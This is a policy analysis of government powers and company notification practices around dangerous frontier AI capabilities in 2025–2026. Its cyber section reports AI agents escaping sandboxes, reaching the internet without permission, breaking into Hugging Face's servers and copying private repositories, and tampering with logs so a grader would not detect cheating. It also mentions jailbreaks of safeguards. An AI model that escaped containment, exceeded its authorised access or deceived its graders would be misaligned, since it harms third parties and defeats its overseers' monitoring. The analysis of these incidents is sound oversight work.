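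Public summaries provide indirect evidence about confidential documents. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could compare the two versions in a later investigation. In the EU, signatories of the Code must publish summaries of their Model Reports when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They must also send the AI Office the full report, so anyone who sees a signatory's new model on the market knows that the office should have received one.

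These summaries are published only if the model is released. If a developer keeps a dangerous model internal, a dated announcement that it has notified an agency might be the public's only evidence.

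## What a government can do after a warning

Suppose a developer tells CAISI in March that an unreleased model gives novices significant help with a biological weapon. The developer had planned to release the model in May, but its filters aren't ready. No federal statute lets officials forbid a company to train or release a model because of what the model can do. They would have to start with requests and, if the company refused, use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as military purchasing and exports.

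### Questions, tests and help for defenders

Officials would want to know which laboratory steps the model helped with, which employees can use it and how the company protects the weights. The company could refuse to answer CAISI without penalty, but not the EU's AI Office.

An agency's own tests would take weeks, but they would show whether the finding held up. The June 2026 executive order on testing before release covers hacking, so biological tests would depend on CAISI's separate agreements with developers. The White House first proposed a 90-day review, then cut it to 30 days after concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or preclearance, so even a test that confirmed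 the danger would not let the government stop the release.

Officials can also help the people the model might endanger, which requires no power over the developer. If the warning is about hacking, they could arrange for the companies that run power grids and hospitals to use the model, so that those companies can repair flaws before attackers find them. If it is about biological weapons, they could check stocks of the relevant treatments and ask firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more closely. These measures would still be useful if a second developer built a model with the same ability. They are slow, though, and two months may be enough to patch software but not to develop a vaccine.

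The government can also ask a company to delay a model's full release. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the government what a new model could do and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners. The company called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an order that led it to switch off its two best models.

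### The government as a customer

A government that buys AI can require testing or a delay in its contracts, and it can refuse to buy from a company that ignores its advice. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence of how far this power extends, although it did not arise from a dangerous test result.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as Axios recounts in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

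Anthropic let the deadline pass that Friday. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) describes.

The Pentagon backed the announcement with formal designations under two laws. One, a defence procurement statute, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or manipulate a product. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the same risk from "any person". Under the 2018 act, an agency must normally warn the company, hear its response, and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It can act first if national security is urgently at stake. The company then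 has 60 days from the notice to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic (2026) told that court that it had not received a determination dated March 3 until March 19.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results:

- In San Francisco, a judge temporarily blocked the designation under the defence statute in March and ruled against the Pentagon again in August. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the judge found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.
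- In Washington, the appeals court left the designation under the 2018 act in place in April. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

After the April ruling, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts, and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere. Other federal agencies could still buy from the company, MeriTalk reported. The restrictions were much narrower than the total ban Hegseth had announced.

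The September ruling nevertheless gives officials wide discretion over whom to exclude. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and the same could be true of any developer that updates or restricts a model after selling it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it objects to "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and to having had no chance to respond beforehand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

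A designation would do little in the biological example. It would keep the model out of the Pentagon's systems, but the developer could still finish training it and sell it to everybody else.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department came much closer to stopping a model in June 2026. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and reach their full hacking abilities. On June 12 the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had often used such letters for semiconductor sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter covered access to the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national anywhere, including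 Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models off for all customers. It complied under protest, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people used. On June 26 Commerce exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the rule for both models on June 30, 18 days after the first letter, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

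The letter took effect at once and required no public evidence. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds for it: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The firm said the models' reported hacking skills gave the concern about diversion a factual basis, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

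Commerce also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite approach to cloud software. Congress is considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that authority in June. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

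Export controls could restrict work on the unreleased model in the example, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals and their employer would need a licence for them to keep working on it. The licence requirement would slow the project, whether or not it made anyone safer. A team with no foreign nationals could continue, and the company could release the model to users in the United States if it could reliably prevent foreign nationals from using it.

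Executives at several developers disliked the improvised approach enough to ask for formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reported that they considered it more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Just Security argues that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, Commerce may be limited to private, one-off directives.

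### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act has two parts that could matter after a warning. One is the power to demand information, which the Commerce Department used to survey developers in January 2024. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no agency already holds the data. The survey went out 88 days after President Biden's order, but a demand to a single company could move faster. Such a demand would be a sound way to obtain test results that CAISI had requested and not received, but it would not delay a release.

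The other part of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to put defence orders ahead of other customers. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February relied on the act's power to compel supply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the law's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the act had never forced a company to make a product it considered unsafe. The administration then apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain designation, according to the legal site Lawfare.

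Congress designed these powers to make companies produce things. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A finished model may not count as scarce, because its developer can copy it as often as it likes. Most of the act is temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. A danger that an American company discovers in its own model fits that description poorly, though officials could cite foreign attempts to steal the model's weights. An order could take effect within days, but it would not cover purely domestic transactions.

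Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the 1977 act. Federal judges relied on that exclusion in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that a model's answers deserve the same protection. No president is known to have used the act to stop an American developer's model.

### European and state limits

Of the powers in this group, only the European Commission's was written for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for better safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

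Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. In the example, a promise to hold back the model until its filters worked would become enforceable. The Act sets no timetable, and an evaluation followed by a dialogue would probably take months. The Commission is not known to have ordered a recall.

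Article 93 of the EU AI Act suits models already on the EU market. The Commission probably could not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, because the Act exempts research.

California and New York cannot block a model based on its abilities. A fine for breaking a framework would usually come only after the release, and under New York's registration rule the state checks only a developer's paperwork. Either state's attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under general business law, but would have to persuade a judge that the company was acting unlawfully.

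| Power | What officials must show | Speed | Use on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: information | A defined defence purpose, and no other source for the data | Weeks to months | Survey of developers, 2024 |
| Defense Production Act: priority orders | Necessary or appropriate for national defence | Days | Threat against Anthropic, 2026 |
| Emergency economic powers | An extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Days | None known |
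| Export controls | Essential technology, or an unacceptable risk of diversion | Same day | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
| Supply-chain designation | A risk of sabotage or manipulation, with no milder remedy | Days if urgent | Designation of Anthropic, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | Probably months | None known |
| California and New York laws | A breach of the developer's duties | Months in court | No power to block a dangerous model |

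### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic objected to the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined what such a statute might contain. The essay opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

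Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a five-part proposal that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do, with access like an employee's. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

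Under this plan, an assessment would be due before the company in the example began using its model internally, and a tester could forbid the May release. The 60-to-90-day wait would not delay that release, because it limits only the use of a new model in AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself and postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes these steps as experiments.

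Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's first call for a slowdown. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

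David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. He argues that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while the many small companies that customise models cannot. Much of this objection fails because the plan covers only frontier companies, so a firm adapting a small model for its clients would have no duties. The objection is stronger against a law that also covers smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those that anyone can download and alter, and regulating them would impose the costs Sacks describes.

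In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's earlier essay on different grounds, arguing that the industry should not regulate itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The November plan partly answers this objection by letting outsiders block a model. Much would still depend on who licensed and paid the testers, because a tester that relied on developers for income would have a reason to be lenient.

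A government could also misuse the power to block a model. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic over the terms of a contract, and Commerce shut down two models for 18 days without publishing its reasons. A statute could guard against this by requiring a written technical finding, a prompt chance for the company to respond and court review, and by making any block expire unless officials renewed it. In the example, CAISI might hold up the May release for 30 days, then have to show a judge that the filters still failed. Congress has not passed any such law, though the Senate's September draft includes a power to block.

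## Biological risk levels in 2025 and whether governments were told

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released models with strong biological knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out that theirs would give novices serious help with making a biological weapon. The federal reporting requirement had ended in January 2025 and California's law did not take effect until January 2026, so the companies' own promises were the main rules in the United States for reporting these findings to the government.

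Public evidence that a company gave notice comes in four strengths, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. A government confirmed that it received notice.
2. The company stated that it gave notice or was about to.
3. A government agency had access to the model before release, but nobody stated that the company gave notice of its finding.
4. Nothing public shows either notice or government access before release.

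Access for testing ranks below notice because an agency's own tests may not reveal what the company concluded.

| Model | Release in 2025 | What the company published | Best public evidence of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | It could not rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold | Company stated that two government institutes would receive its report |
| Grok 4 | July 9 | Test results about six weeks after release | Nothing public |
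| ChatGPT Agent | July 17 | It treated the model as High in biology, as a precaution | Government access before release, no stated notice |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1 | The model reached an alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level | Nothing public on notice; timing of British tests unclear |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | It treated the reasoning version as High in biology, as a precaution | Government access before release, no stated notice |

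No government is known to have confirmed that it was notified in any of these cases. The companies may still have told an agency, since a private letter would leave no public record. They gave release dates but no separate dates for their findings, so outsiders can't tell how long each company had known before release.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ASL-2 protections. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal testing, Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models.

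In the main trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 per cent on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, and people with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the control group's, compared with 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 times for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant still made critical mistakes.

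Anthropic's analysts had estimated that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, but the groups were small, and Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points either side of both averages. If the control group had averaged 22 per cent, the multiple would have been about 2.9. Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

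Anthropic also set two long virology tasks. It treated a score below 50 per cent as reassuring and one above 80 per cent as a sign that a model had the dangerous ability. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk at certain steps towards a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

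Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how help measured in a test translates into real-world help. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the same question for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published three weeks after the release.

### Whether Anthropic owed a notice, and whether it gave one

Anthropic's clause committed the company to notify a US government body if a model "requires" more protection than ASL-2. When it announced the new protections for Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them, and that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. A lawyer could argue from this that no notice was due.

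That argument is weak, because Anthropic had promised to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not rule that out. The policy's glossary defines ASL-3 as the safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", and the system card lists ASL-3 as the safeguards "required for Claude Opus 4". Anthropic later confirmed in a post that it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. Opus 4 therefore met the condition, even though Anthropic said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing cleared it.

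Anthropic came closer than the other companies to stating that it had given notice. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Opus 4 before its release, looking at weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic wrote that both "will also receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report". The report contained Anthropic's own evidence on the threshold, so delivering it to the American institute would have fulfilled the clause. Anthropic also wrote that it shares its complete weapons assessment, including results too sensitive to publish, with partners that evaluate its models before deployment.

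However, "will receive" meant that the report had not yet been delivered when Anthropic published the system card, and neither institute is known to have confirmed receiving it. Because the clause had no deadline, a copy sent weeks later would still have satisfied it. Less than two weeks after the release, the Commerce Department renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it new instructions.

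Both governments later described their work with Anthropic without mentioning a report. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) covers security flaws and how to measure them. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access to models and non-public details of safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that the two bodies had access at various stages of development. These documents support the claim that officials could test Anthropic's models, but they do not show that officials received the company's conclusion about Opus 4.

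For chemical and nuclear weapons, Anthropic got some of its information from government. It ran no chemical tests and relied partly on analysis by the two institutes. It left nuclear and radiological evaluation to a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave it only high-level results and guidance. Officials might therefore have known about a dangerous nuclear ability before Anthropic did, in which case a notification clause triggered by the company's own finding would have added little.

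Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy and of some lapses in following it, such as a round of tests that finished three days late in 2024. As of May 2026, the log had no entry on whether Anthropic notified the government about Opus 4. Anthropic may have sent a notice and seen no reason to record it.

### OpenAI's forecast in June

On June 18, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its coming models to reach High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. It still placed o3, then one of its strongest models, below that level. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He said that stopping 99 per cent of harmful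 uses would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection".

The forecast gave officials and the public 29 days' warning before OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. OpenAI did not name the model, give an exact date or publish results for it, so the forecast could help an agency prepare in general but not judge a particular release.

OpenAI also wrote that it was working with CAISI, the UK institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and that it would invite government researchers to a biodefence meeting in July. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the company wanted to do more with the national laboratories. OpenAI could have shared details of the upcoming model in any of these settings, but it did not say that it had.

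### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, on July 17. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious.

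The new model performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The rating therefore reflected a change in OpenAI's judgement more than a change in the model. A rule that required notice at a preset score might have applied to o3 in the spring, while a rule that depended on the company's decision would have applied only in July.

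The same post noted that OpenAI was, for the first time, relying on its safeguards to argue that a release was safe. Until then, it had been able to argue that its models lacked the dangerous ability. Officials would have had good reason to want notice of that change, because the public's protection now depended on whether the safeguards worked.

British officials were in a good position to learn of it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the UK institute began trying to break the company's biological safeguards in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and versions of models with some guardrails removed. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed its products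 or retrained its filters in response to some of them.

People with that much access would probably have realised that OpenAI was preparing for a High model. But OpenAI did not say whether or when it told the institute about its decision on ChatGPT Agent. A team can also look for holes in a filter without knowing how much the model helps a novice.

There is less evidence about whether American officials were told. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but the work OpenAI described concerned the product's security. CAISI found two flaws that, combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, let an attack succeed in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had also been evaluating the chemical and biological abilities of OpenAI's models for more than a year. OpenAI did not make clear whether those evaluations included ChatGPT Agent, or whether CAISI knew of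 the High rating before the public did.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the company to notify governments of a biological finding, so OpenAI would not have broken it by giving no notice. The company could argue that it did more than it promised by warning the public in June and giving British testers access to its safeguards.

OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, for the same precautionary reason. That model came out on August 7, five days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, so the AI Office should in principle have received a Model Report with test results. The office could not yet enforce the duty, and it is not known to have announced whether it received the report. The other four models came out before the EU duties began.

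### Gemini 2.5

Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about hard problems, to paying subscribers on August 1. In the model card, Google reported that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to reach the alert threshold for its CBRN Critical Capability Level. Google did not conclude that the model had reached that level, but added safeguards as a precaution.

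Google's notification clause did not cover this finding, because it applied only to models that had reached a Critical Capability Level.

The public record on contact with governments is thin, and part of it concerns an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released in March. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model without detailed safety information. Google replied that outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, test its models. This reply does not establish that the institute had Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, or that Google told anybody about Deep Think's alert threshold.

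Google had no announced testing agreement with CAISI until May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It therefore had no public, regular channel to American officials before then, though it could still have contacted them.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published a model card on August 20, the date of its *Risk Management Framework*. Grok 4 scored well above human experts on a test of virology troubleshooting. That result alone did not set it apart from its rivals. Anthropic considered the same test saturated, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22.1 per cent.

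xAI's threshold also measures something different from the other companies' thresholds. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the safeguards fail, so a model could know a great deal about weapons and remain within the limit as long as it refused to answer. If xAI had tied a notice to this threshold, officials would have heard about weak filters but not about dangerous knowledge behind strong ones.

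Neither xAI nor any government agency is known to have said publicly that a government tested Grok 4 before its release or was told about its abilities. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but they are too loosely worded to determine whether it broke them.

### What outside reviewers checked

Outside reviewers in 2025 mostly examined whether companies had tested their models well and protected them adequately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credits Anthropic with a trial on human participants and lists none for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Those six therefore had less direct evidence of how much their models helped novices, and even a frank notice from them to a government would have relied mainly on test questions, expert opinion and staff judgement.

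In its later comparison of safety frameworks, the institute found that the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mostly qualitative. It saw no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests. An outsider reading the published scores would therefore struggle to tell when a threshold had been crossed, and so when a notice was due. The institute found that xAI's thresholds were numerical but not tied to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards. The institute's 2025 AI Safety Index also has an indicator that covers both serious incident reporting and government notification.

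Reviewers disagreed about how much credit the companies deserved for caution. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT Agent High without definitive evidence and for bringing in outside testers. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was more critical, reporting that Anthropic had released Opus 4 after abandoning an earlier promise to define the next safety level first. Anthropic had recorded that change in its March 2025 policy update, explaining that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels.

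Neither assessment established whether anyone had notified a government. Anyone could request Anthropic's report on Opus 4 from NIST under the Freedom of Information Act. NIST might withhold the contents as confidential commercial information, but its response could still reveal that it held a copy. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside compliance review about once a year, and the reviewers could have checked by asking to see the notice.

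Besides Opus 4, Anthropic released several models under ASL-3, including Claude Opus 4.5, before it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and most likely dropped the notification clause. Each of those models would have required its own notice, so a check limited to Opus 4 would have covered only some of the notices Anthropic had to give.

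## Cyber capabilities and agent incidents in 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI told the public that an unreleased model might have a dangerous hacking ability, one day after reaching that conclusion. By August 12, its security team had recorded that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but OpenAI did not tell Australia for another 29 days. OpenAI's safety framework did not commit the company to notifying a government in either case.

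### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI also wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and some safety organisations to test the model. It named no agency, and the future tense suggests that most of this testing had not started. OpenAI may have shared scores with officials in the preceding days or called them that night, but it did not say so. The conclusion was less than a day old, so OpenAI could have told officials about it privately only hours before announcing it.

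This is weaker evidence that governments were notified than Anthropic's 2025 statement that two government institutes would receive its report on Claude Opus 4. However, a public announcement reached every government at once, including those with no testing agreement.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model. It planned a broad release soon but limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). While testing Astra, OpenAI found that the model had discovered two unknown software flaws, and the company was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The announcement came 25 days after the first warning, which gave officials some time to prepare.

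Soon after Astra's release, the watchdog group The Midas Project complained that OpenAI may have violated SB 53, a California law, by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerned disclosure to the public, as SB 53 had not required OpenAI to tell the state about the Critical finding.

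In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it said outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered the model first to a limited number of customers. A government that had prepared for Astra would want to know how much more capable the new model was, but OpenAI had not promised to tell it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

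Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It wrote then that it had been discussing that ability with US officials, so some officials knew about the model no later than the public did, and probably earlier. This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for Astra, because Anthropic described talks that had already begun, but it does not show when they began or whether officials saw the test results.

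The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, and its evaluation included a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to the blog Notes by Lex. Also in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

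Anthropic's discussions with officials were voluntary. It had most likely dropped its notification clause in February, and even the old clause had no threshold for hacking.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills entered Hugging Face's production systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

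Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it connected its test to the intrusion and told Hugging Face. That day it also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21.

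OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same hacking test, but they decided not to stop it.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and shut the server down. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, four days before the first intrusion at Hugging Face.

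OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The outside reviewers, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, could not settle when it should have acted. Mission Local reported that they had agreed to examine only June 26 to July 13 and not to assess how effectively OpenAI had investigated. By July 5, nobody outside OpenAI had suffered a major break-in, so a rule covering only completed incidents would not have required a report that day. A rule covering near misses might have, and officials could then have asked why the tests were about to resume.

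GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. Both proposals fit this incident, since the reviewers worked within limits OpenAI had set.

### What OpenAI reported to Europe and California

GovAI confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the intrusion. A Commission official had said on July 31 that OpenAI gave notice before its incident became public. The official must have meant before OpenAI's own announcement, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. If the official was right, OpenAI notified the Commission on July 20 or 21, well within the five days that the EU Code of Practice allows for serious cyber breaches.

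Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

By contrast, OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report in another case, known as the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The lack of a report does not prove a violation, because the EU rules leave the threshold for a serious incident unclear, but it meant that the AI Office had to rely on informal contact.

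In the United States, KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face. KQED's account of the statement named no agency and gave no date.

California's 15-day deadline, counted from July 20, would have fallen on August 4. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the law's categories.

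There was some evidence for the remaining category, a model that deceives its developer. Mission Local reported that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI wrote that models had tried to tamper with their records so that an automated grader would not notice the cheating. It said that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs its graders and monitors relied on, and that it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers.

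A regulator could argue that the grader was one of the developer's controls and that a failed deception still counts. It would be harder to argue that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is also required. Stealing test answers from another company does not obviously meet that standard, although the skills involved might alarm an official.

No incident report under SB 53 is publicly known. This is weak evidence that nobody filed one, because the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

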